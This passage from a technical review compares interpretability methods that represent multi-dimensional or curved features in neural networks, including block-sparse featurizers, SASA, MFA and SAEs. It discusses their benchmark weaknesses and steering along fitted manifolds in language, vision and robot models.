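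Neither the best block size nor the stable rank carries over to text. Both come from the last layer of one vision model, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the figure of three may reflect that model's spatial tasks. A language model would need its own accuracy floor, based on next-token prediction or some other use of text. The six-dimensional curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that concepts in language models may also have different sizes from those in the vision model.

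The closest evidence from text gives no single best block size. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries, with 12,288 directions and 120 active coefficients, blocks of 2, the smallest size tested, best preserved next-token predictions. Blocks of 8 had the lowest absorption on concept families. A classifier using up to 24 coordinates to identify a member of a family was 92.4% accurate with blocks of 2, 95.7% with blocks of 4 and 6, and 91.4% with blocks of 8.

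### Synthetic data and built-in assumptions

With synthetic data, researchers can check recovery directly because they know every shape and its contribution to every activation. But they also choose how the shapes combine, and that choice can determine which method performs best. The data used to test BSFs are sums of several shapes in small subspaces, which is the structure that BSFs assume. Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic features also occupy small subspaces and add together, and all are equally frequent and equally strong on average.

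The same kind of test could favour a competing method. MFA assumes a single active region, so data with four shapes in every activation violate this assumption. Data with one active region at a time, centred away from the origin, would suit MFA much better, and a circle made of 32 fixed directions would suit an SAE. Varying the number of active shapes from one upward would be more informative than a single score because it would show where the ranking changes.

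Feature frequency also affects recovery. In the experiment with 3,200 known directions, Shi and colleagues report that BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7% to 9% of the directions when some features were much more common than others, and nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A test in which every manifold appears equally often therefore gives little evidence about how well a method recovers rare manifolds, which researchers are least likely to know about already.

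Shi and colleagues also describe a harder synthetic benchmark, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and only 4,096 atoms to recover them. Its features form hierarchies, occur together and differ greatly in frequency. One group of SAEs reconstructed these data well but recovered the features poorly, because their encoders relied on the overlap between true directions. The sparsity level that recovered the directions best also differed from the level that recovered the pattern of activity best. All the features are single directions, which favours SAEs in one respect. Adding circles and surfaces would give a test that doesn't fully match the assumptions of either SAEs or block and manifold methods.

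Models trained on board games offer a compromise, since the network is real and the state of the game is known. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs for a chess model scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model. The score can depend heavily on which pieces are counted, as SAEs at an early layer scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included and 0.01 when they were not. Chess positions are discrete, however, so a test of curved features would need a game with a continuous or cyclic state.

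### Preserving the model's predictions

A common test for real language models is the CE score, which measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its original activations. With 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients in GPT-2, SASA scored 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs scored between 99.6% and 99.7%.

The scores look close because 0% corresponds to setting the activation to zero, which is very destructive. SASA's reconstructions did 1.3% of that damage and TopK's did 0.4%, about a third as much, so the blocks reconstruct activations less well at that budget. The score doesn't identify which concepts were lost, though, and a featurizer can score well by splitting every circle into pieces.

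### Benchmarks written for single numbers

*SAEBench* uses eight metrics to evaluate more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The metrics cover concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and the separation of concepts, and they rank SAE types in different orders. They were designed for features with one coefficient each, so anyone who applies them to blocks has to decide what counts as a feature.

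Dalili and Mahdavi scored each coordinate of a block separately when they tested for absorption of first letters, although the axes inside a block are largely arbitrary. For concept families, they scored each block as a whole, which avoids that problem but compares a block's six directions with a single direction.

The rule for *full absorption* may also partly explain SASA's lower rate, 8.7% against 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. The rule requires all the main features for a letter to have coefficients below $10^{-8}$ while another feature carries much of the information. An inactive SAE atom meets this threshold because its coefficient is exactly zero, but a coordinate in an active block almost never does, even if it contributes nothing useful on that token. Some results are also noisy. TopK's mean absorption on families was 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 18 points over three training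 runs.

Automated labelling has a more fundamental mismatch with blocks. In the SAEBench version, a language model reads examples that activate a feature, writes a description, and uses that description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi applied this method to 1,000 features per dictionary, reducing each block to a single number, the length of its contribution. SASA scored a few points below ordinary SAEs.

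Reducing a block's activation to its length discards the position inside the block, which is the information a block is supposed to add. A block described as "days of the week" could earn a perfect score even if the positions of the seven days inside it were scrambled, and so could an SAE atom for Tuesday. The test measures how easily someone can describe when a feature is active, but it doesn't reward a block for keeping the days in order or penalize an SAE for separating them. In a more suitable test, a judge would predict a passage's position inside the block from a description of the block's axes or shape.

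Shafran and colleagues came closer to this when they interpreted MFA's local coordinates. Human judges compared an activation's nearest neighbours within a region to the most distant points, and looked for a concept that only the neighbours shared. Their labelling of individual local directions is harder to assess. The language model and the human annotators could both answer "no pattern" but rarely did. The directions may all be meaningful, or the task may make it too easy to find a theme in any dozen passages. Mixing in randomly chosen sets of passages would distinguish these explanations.

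Random baselines also matter for the other metrics. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values during training. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures, though they did worse at controlling a specific behaviour. Blocks need to be compared with random blocks of the same size, because a larger random subspace captures more of almost any concept.

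### Probes, training runs and interventions

Probes do not need labels in words. Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on complete BSF codes and compared them with classifiers trained on DINOv3's original activations. The codes did better on image classification but did not surpass the original activations on labelling regions or estimating depth. Comparing against the original activations is useful because a code can beat an SAE and still lose information present in the activations. However, a probe on a complete code cannot show whether one block holds a concept, because the classifier can combine many blocks.

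Blocks are also harder to compare across training runs. Because the axes inside a block can rotate, the comparison must use whole subspaces or patterns of activity. Large subspaces also overlap more by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, but two random 64-dimensional subspaces usually contain a pair of directions, one from each, with a cosine near 0.25. A threshold chosen for atoms would therefore make large blocks look more stable than they are.

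Among the 500 most active SASA blocks in GPT-2, the largest cosine between directions in two different blocks had a median of 0.131 across pairs. Random subspaces of five or six dimensions would give about 0.13 to 0.15, so a typical pair of blocks overlaps no more than chance would predict. This is evidence that the active blocks are not redundant copies, but it doesn't show that another training run would find the same ones.

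*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* compared ten training runs and found that most blocks had clear counterparts across runs. But the data were synthetic, and the experiment didn't test ordinary SAEs in the same way. Dalili and Mahdavi's repeated runs on GPT-2 measure how much the scores vary, but not whether the same blocks reappear.

Interventions give stronger evidence that a model uses what a featurizer has found, provided that the controls remove the same number of dimensions, since removing eight will often have a larger effect than removing one. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi used random subspaces of the same size as controls. They also removed the block that ranked next at detecting months, and the probability of month names fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The large effect of removing the month block was therefore specific to that block. But the experiment didn't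 include a group of eight SAE atoms as a control, so it can't show that the directions had to be learned as a block.

### The methods side by side

The table covers the main methods whose unit is a group of atoms, a subspace or a region. For SMixAE, it lists the metrics and baselines from Fel and colleagues' test on synthetic data.

| Method | Unit | Aim | Models tested | Metrics | Baselines | Main limit its authors report |
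|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with Ising regrouping | Group of atoms | Find manifolds that an SAE has spread over many atoms | Llama 3.1 8B; synthetic data | Restricted R², separation of known concepts, plots | Four other measures of how atoms are related | Atoms with several unrelated meanings make groups unreliable |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Block of fixed size | Hold each manifold in one subspace | DINOv3, InceptionV1, SDXL; synthetic data | Shape recovery, description length, stable rank, class detection | SAE, SMixAE, MFA | Probably a poor match for language and video |
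| BSF with Tournament Top-K | Block of fixed size | Stop two blocks from sharing a manifold | Synthetic data | Shape recovery over several training runs | BSF with ordinary selection | No full explanation of why blocks split shapes |
| SASA | Block with a penalty on unneeded dimensions | Prevent splitting of features with several dimensions | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B; synthetic data | CE score, absorption, member prediction, automated labels, interventions | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs; published ReLU SAEs | A learned subspace has no ready-made interpretable axes |
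| MFA | Gaussian region with local directions | Describe the local geometry of activations | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Localization, steering, judgments of interpretability | Principal components, public SAEs, supervised methods | Complex concepts often span several regions |
| SMixAE | Small expert | Find manifolds without labels | Language models; synthetic data | Shape recovery | SAE, BSFs, MFA | Poor recovery of shapes from synthetic sums |

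None of these methods can be ranked against all the others. MFA and the regrouped SAEs were both tested on Llama 3.1 8B, but at different layers and with different tests. SASA was tested on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, while Fel and colleagues tested their BSFs only on vision models. The one experiment that includes BSFs, SMixAE and MFA together uses synthetic sums.

The most important missing comparison for language is between blocks and regrouped SAE atoms. On synthetic data, regrouping atoms closed much of their gap with blocks, so comparing a block with a single atom can overstate what block training adds. Bhalla and colleagues measured how many atoms it takes to represent a known manifold in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, but nobody has reported the same measurement for blocks trained on those activations. For language models, nobody has reported a full description length for these methods, checked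 whether repeated runs recover the same individual blocks, or tested blocks with nearly frozen random directions.

A useful experiment would train an SAE, a BSF, SASA, SMixAE and MFA on the same layer and the same tokens, and tune each with equal effort. It would report results at equal numbers of active coefficients and at equal numbers of bits, and regroup the SAE's atoms before scoring them. It would also test concepts that are simply present or absent, because otherwise a method that recovers the weekday circle by merging unrelated features would appear best.

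## Steering and analysis with curved features

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual method adds a fixed direction, which moves the activation in a straight line. If a concept lies on a curve, a researcher can move the activation along the curve instead. Experiments on language models favour the curved path, but the researchers nearly always used labelled examples to locate the curve. Most of the evidence that featurizers can find useful shapes of this kind without labels comes from vision and robot models.

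### Straight and curved paths

On a weekday circle of radius 1, put Monday at angle 0, so that Thursday is at about 154°. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the activations for the two days, the straight path is

$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the straight path passes about 0.22 from the centre, where no natural weekday activation lies. The curved path keeps the radius at 1 and increases the angle steadily, reaching Tuesday after a third of the way and Wednesday after two thirds.

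The straight path also crosses the directions for Tuesday and then Wednesday, but it turns from one to the other in about 11% of its length, at roughly a quarter of the normal radius. If later layers treat a small radius as weak evidence for a weekday, the output should become uncertain near the middle of the path and then switch quickly to Thursday.

A straight path and a path along the curve end at the same point, so following the curve has no advantage if the goal is only to replace Monday with Thursday. It matters for the values in between and for changing a concept by a controlled amount.

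### Curves fitted to Llama's answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts asked for sums involving weekdays, months, letters or ages. They took activations at the last token of a late layer, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in a space of 64 principal components. If $s(u)$ is the activation at position $u$ on this curve, manifold steering follows

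$$s\bigl((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\bigr).$$

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all the possible answers, with one extra entry for every other token. The weekday outputs form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was

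$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\bigl\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\bigr\| ,$$

where the square roots apply to each entry.

In the table, *distance match* is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. *Departure* is how far the steered outputs are from the curve of natural outputs, summed over 50 points on each path, so lower is better.

| Task | Distance match, curve | Distance match, line | Departure, curve | Departure, line |
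|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the line. Near the middle of the line, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

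Some of this gap may come from an uneven comparison. Linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The curve also passed through the average activation for every age between the endpoints, while the line used only the endpoints.

Steering could instead move in short straight steps between the same averages, without any curve. On the circle, the midpoint of a straight step between neighbouring days is still at 90% of the normal radius. Bhalla and colleagues used such steps in their steering experiment on the same model, for example from the average activation for Wednesday to the one for Thursday. The tasks included naming a colour from its hex code and describing a temperature in words. The output changed smoothly, which shows that the shape affects behaviour, but steps this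 short barely distinguish a curve from a line.

Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is more convincing. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. They gave the search the intermediate outputs but not the intermediate activations. The resulting path still bent towards the fitted curve, which accounted for 77% of its variance for weekdays, 75% for months, 78% for letters and 47% for ages. The straight line accounted for between 23% and 42%. The match is far from perfect, especially for ages, so activations away from the curve can produce similar outputs.

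The method also works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. They fitted a surface to the activations, using the known position of each square. Moving along one coordinate of this surface shifted the model's predictions horizontally across the grid and barely changed their vertical position.

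Another coordinate can represent uncertainty. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the team grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed a circle, and together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for smaller numbers kept the days in order, but outputs were less certain on the circles for larger numbers.

Their last test used a small video model that predicts how a car moves in a valley. On the straight path between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path the car moved smoothly. The distances again matched almost perfectly ($r = 0.99$), but this is weak evidence because the team calculated the model's "output" probabilities for each position from distances between activations, so the two geometries were already related.

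### Changing an average without changing the spread

An intervention on one quantity can also change another. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean and standard deviation. They call these implicit estimates beliefs. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along one curve when the standard deviation was fixed at 100, and the activations for different standard deviations lay along another when the mean was fixed at 500.

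They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Along a straight path, the predictions around 500 were spread much too widely. Steering along a curve through the average activations moved the mean and kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

The model can predict a wide spread even without steering, as the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The problem with the straight path is that it changes the spread when the researcher meant to leave it alone.

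An independent reproduction found the same difference between the two paths. It also confirmed that adding a shift along the mean curve to a shift along the standard-deviation curve predicts the right activation only near the point where the curves cross, with larger errors for more extreme combinations. The mean and standard deviation thus seem to share one curved surface rather than contribute separate curves that add. This surface fits the additive mixture of manifolds only if it counts as a single manifold. The reproduction fell short of the original result on how closely interpolated linear probes match trained ones, even with the original code, but steering along the average activations does not rely on those probes.

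### Finding the curve without labels

All of these curves depend on labels: the correct answer to a sum, the value inserted into a template, or the distribution that generated the numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupervised procedure would make the method much more widely applicable. They also give a definition of a good path that needs no labels, in which steps count as longer where natural activations are rare. If $p(h)$ is the density of natural activations at $h$, the length of a path $\pi$ is

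$$\int_0^1 \frac{\|\dot\pi(t)\|}{\sqrt{\alpha\,p(\pi(t)) + \beta}}\;dt ,$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. From Monday to Thursday, the arc is about 1.4 times as long as the straight line in ordinary distance. The shortest path therefore follows the circle if steps through its interior count more than about 1.4 times as much as steps along it. The steering experiments used the fitted curves instead of this formula. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) takes a related approach, using an autoencoder to learn the geometry that determines the path.

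In ordinary text, however, an activation also contains many other concepts, so the density of whole activations does not isolate the weekdays. The templates avoided this problem because little besides the concept varied. A researcher could first use a featurizer to isolate the concept, then fit a curve to one block's codes on natural text.

No one appears to have tested this combination on a language model. In the closest precedent, Engels and colleagues steered Mistral 7B in a plane they found by grouping SAE atoms without labels, but they needed labels to place the days of the week on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues also grouped atoms without labels, using an Ising method, but they steered with averages from labelled templates.

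### What blocks found in vision models

The image classifier InceptionV1 gives a clear example of a block capturing a known shape. Some early neurons in the model respond to curved lines, each within a narrow range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. SAE atoms fill most of the gaps, but each atom still covers only some of the orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block of 16 directions that stays active at every orientation.

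The first wave in this block's contribution completes one cycle as a curve rotates through 360°, so it distinguishes every orientation. The second repeats every 180° and the third every 120°. The result is a rippled circle, much like the one that text statistics predict for the months of the year.

Earlier work observed that some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180°. Fel and colleagues explain this by saying that these neurons read from the second wave. The block only approximates the network's response to curves. The first three waves carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block, compared with 44%, 26% and 17% in the original response, so the block emphasizes the simple circle and loses some of the finer structure.

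Fel and colleagues searched the vision model DINOv3 for blocks that respond to lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models under a moving virtual sun and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the sun's position. One block tracked the object's brightness and another the amount of cast shadow, whichever object was in the scene. Training used no labels, but the search relied on the known lighting. Fel and colleagues argue that an SAE would divide lighting among many atoms. However, the first block represented brightness by its length, which is a single number, so one atom could in principle track it too.

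Other blocks capture variation in kind as well as in strength. Images generated to match different points in one block changed smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Blocks also detected object classes better than single atoms did when labels were used to fit a direction inside each block, and the advantage grew with block size.

Fel and colleagues tested steering inside a block on the image generator SDXL. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four steps of image generation. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids. For other objects, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points that bends to follow a cloud of data, to the activations inside a block. According to their plain-language account, moving across the grid changed the brim, crown and orientation of a hat, or the milk pattern and spoon position in a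 cup of coffee.

Here, a featurizer finds the subspace, and natural activations then show which parts of it are occupied. This procedure is still missing for language models. The SDXL evidence consists of selected images, with no matched test on SAE atoms and no measure of image quality, so it shows that steering inside a block works but not that it works better than steering with SAE atoms. The axes of the grid also have no fixed meaning, so a user has to explore the grid to find a particular hat.

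### Blocks and SAE atoms in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports the most direct steering comparison between blocks and atoms. These robot models take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and produce arm movements. The team trained BSFs with 21 active blocks of three directions each and SAEs with 63 active atoms on the same set of about 52 million activations, so both used 63 coordinates per token.

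In the first experiment, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one of them, and the team edited features to redirect the robot's reach to the other. An automated search looked for a small set of features whose edits produced at least 75% of the effect of fully replacing the model's activations. The team then tested the same features in a situation the search had not used. The results table gives averages over 52 comparisons, where *effect* is the share of the full replacement's effect.

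| Place of the edit | Blocks needed | Atoms needed | Effect with blocks | Effect with atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 3.50 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 36.25 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Token that determines the action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The edits used fewer blocks than atoms, which makes the block edits easier to inspect, but they changed more coordinates because each block has three. At the object word, the edits changed about 6.5 coordinates with blocks and 3.5 with atoms. On the image patches, they changed about 61 with blocks and 36 with atoms, and the atoms also transferred better to the new situation. A BSF trained to weight errors by their effect on the robot's actions did somewhat better on the image patches, with 16.33 blocks and an effect of 88.3%, but worse in the other two places.

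In the second experiment, the robot had to put an object in a basket, while a fixed edit at the object word was meant to redirect it to a different object for the whole task. Each method had 60 trials, covering three pairs of objects in both directions. With blocks, the robot went for the new object in all 60 trials and completed the task in 56 (93.3%). With atoms, it went for the new object in 53 and completed the task in 45 (75.0%).

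Blocks did better in all six edit directions, so the gap does not come from a single pair. However, each direction used one fixed set of features per method, so the comparison covers only six sets per method, repeated ten times. The edits also replaced one object's code with another's instead of following a curve inside a block. The results therefore support grouping feature directions into blocks, but they do not test whether curved paths help.

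The team also used a block to filter training data. In the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$, one block was active at 56 of 81 labelled moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 moments of successful grasping. They used it to find similar moments in DROID, a collection of about 75,000 robot demonstrations, and retrained the model without training it on the actions around those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

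To measure the effect, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The table shows the average time over 15 trials and the success rate in 20 ordinary trials. The rival methods selected about the same amount of data.

| How the team chose the data to leave out | Time to reopen | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 3.13 s | 90% |
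| At random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Similarity to labelled recoveries | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Difference between average activations | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence on recovery | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Activity of the block | 12.93 s | 100% |

The paper's text gives different times from the table for the first and last rows (1.89 and 14.25 seconds over five trials), but both sets of figures show a large effect in the same direction. However, none of the alternatives was an SAE atom. The selection also depended only on how strongly the block was active and on how many tokens, not on the position inside it. The result therefore shows that this feature is useful, but not that it needed three dimensions.

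### The missing test for language models

Nobody has reported a steering test in language models that compares blocks found without labels with both SAE atoms and simple steering vectors, such as the difference between two average activations. Dalili and Mahdavi did not compare steering by blocks with steering by atoms, the steering tests of MFA used only the centres of its regions, and Wurgaft and colleagues used labels to fit their curves.

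A fair comparison would give every method the same few labelled examples, enough to choose a feature and mark a start and a target, but not the values in between. The BSF would have to infer the rest of the path from codes on unlabelled text. If it did better, two controls would help explain why. Steering along a straight path inside the same block would show how much following the curve helps. To measure the benefit of training the directions as a block, the BSF could be compared with a group of SAE atoms with as many coordinates. Scoring should cover side effects as well as success, since changing Monday to Thursday should not also change the year or make the text less fluent.

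Weekdays would be the easy case, because the model can name the day directly in its next token. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, flattery and persuasion as harder targets. The effects of these concepts spread over a whole reply, and there is no agreed scale for labeling their intermediate values. A method that finds curves without labels would be most useful for such concepts, but it is not yet known whether they lie on curves.
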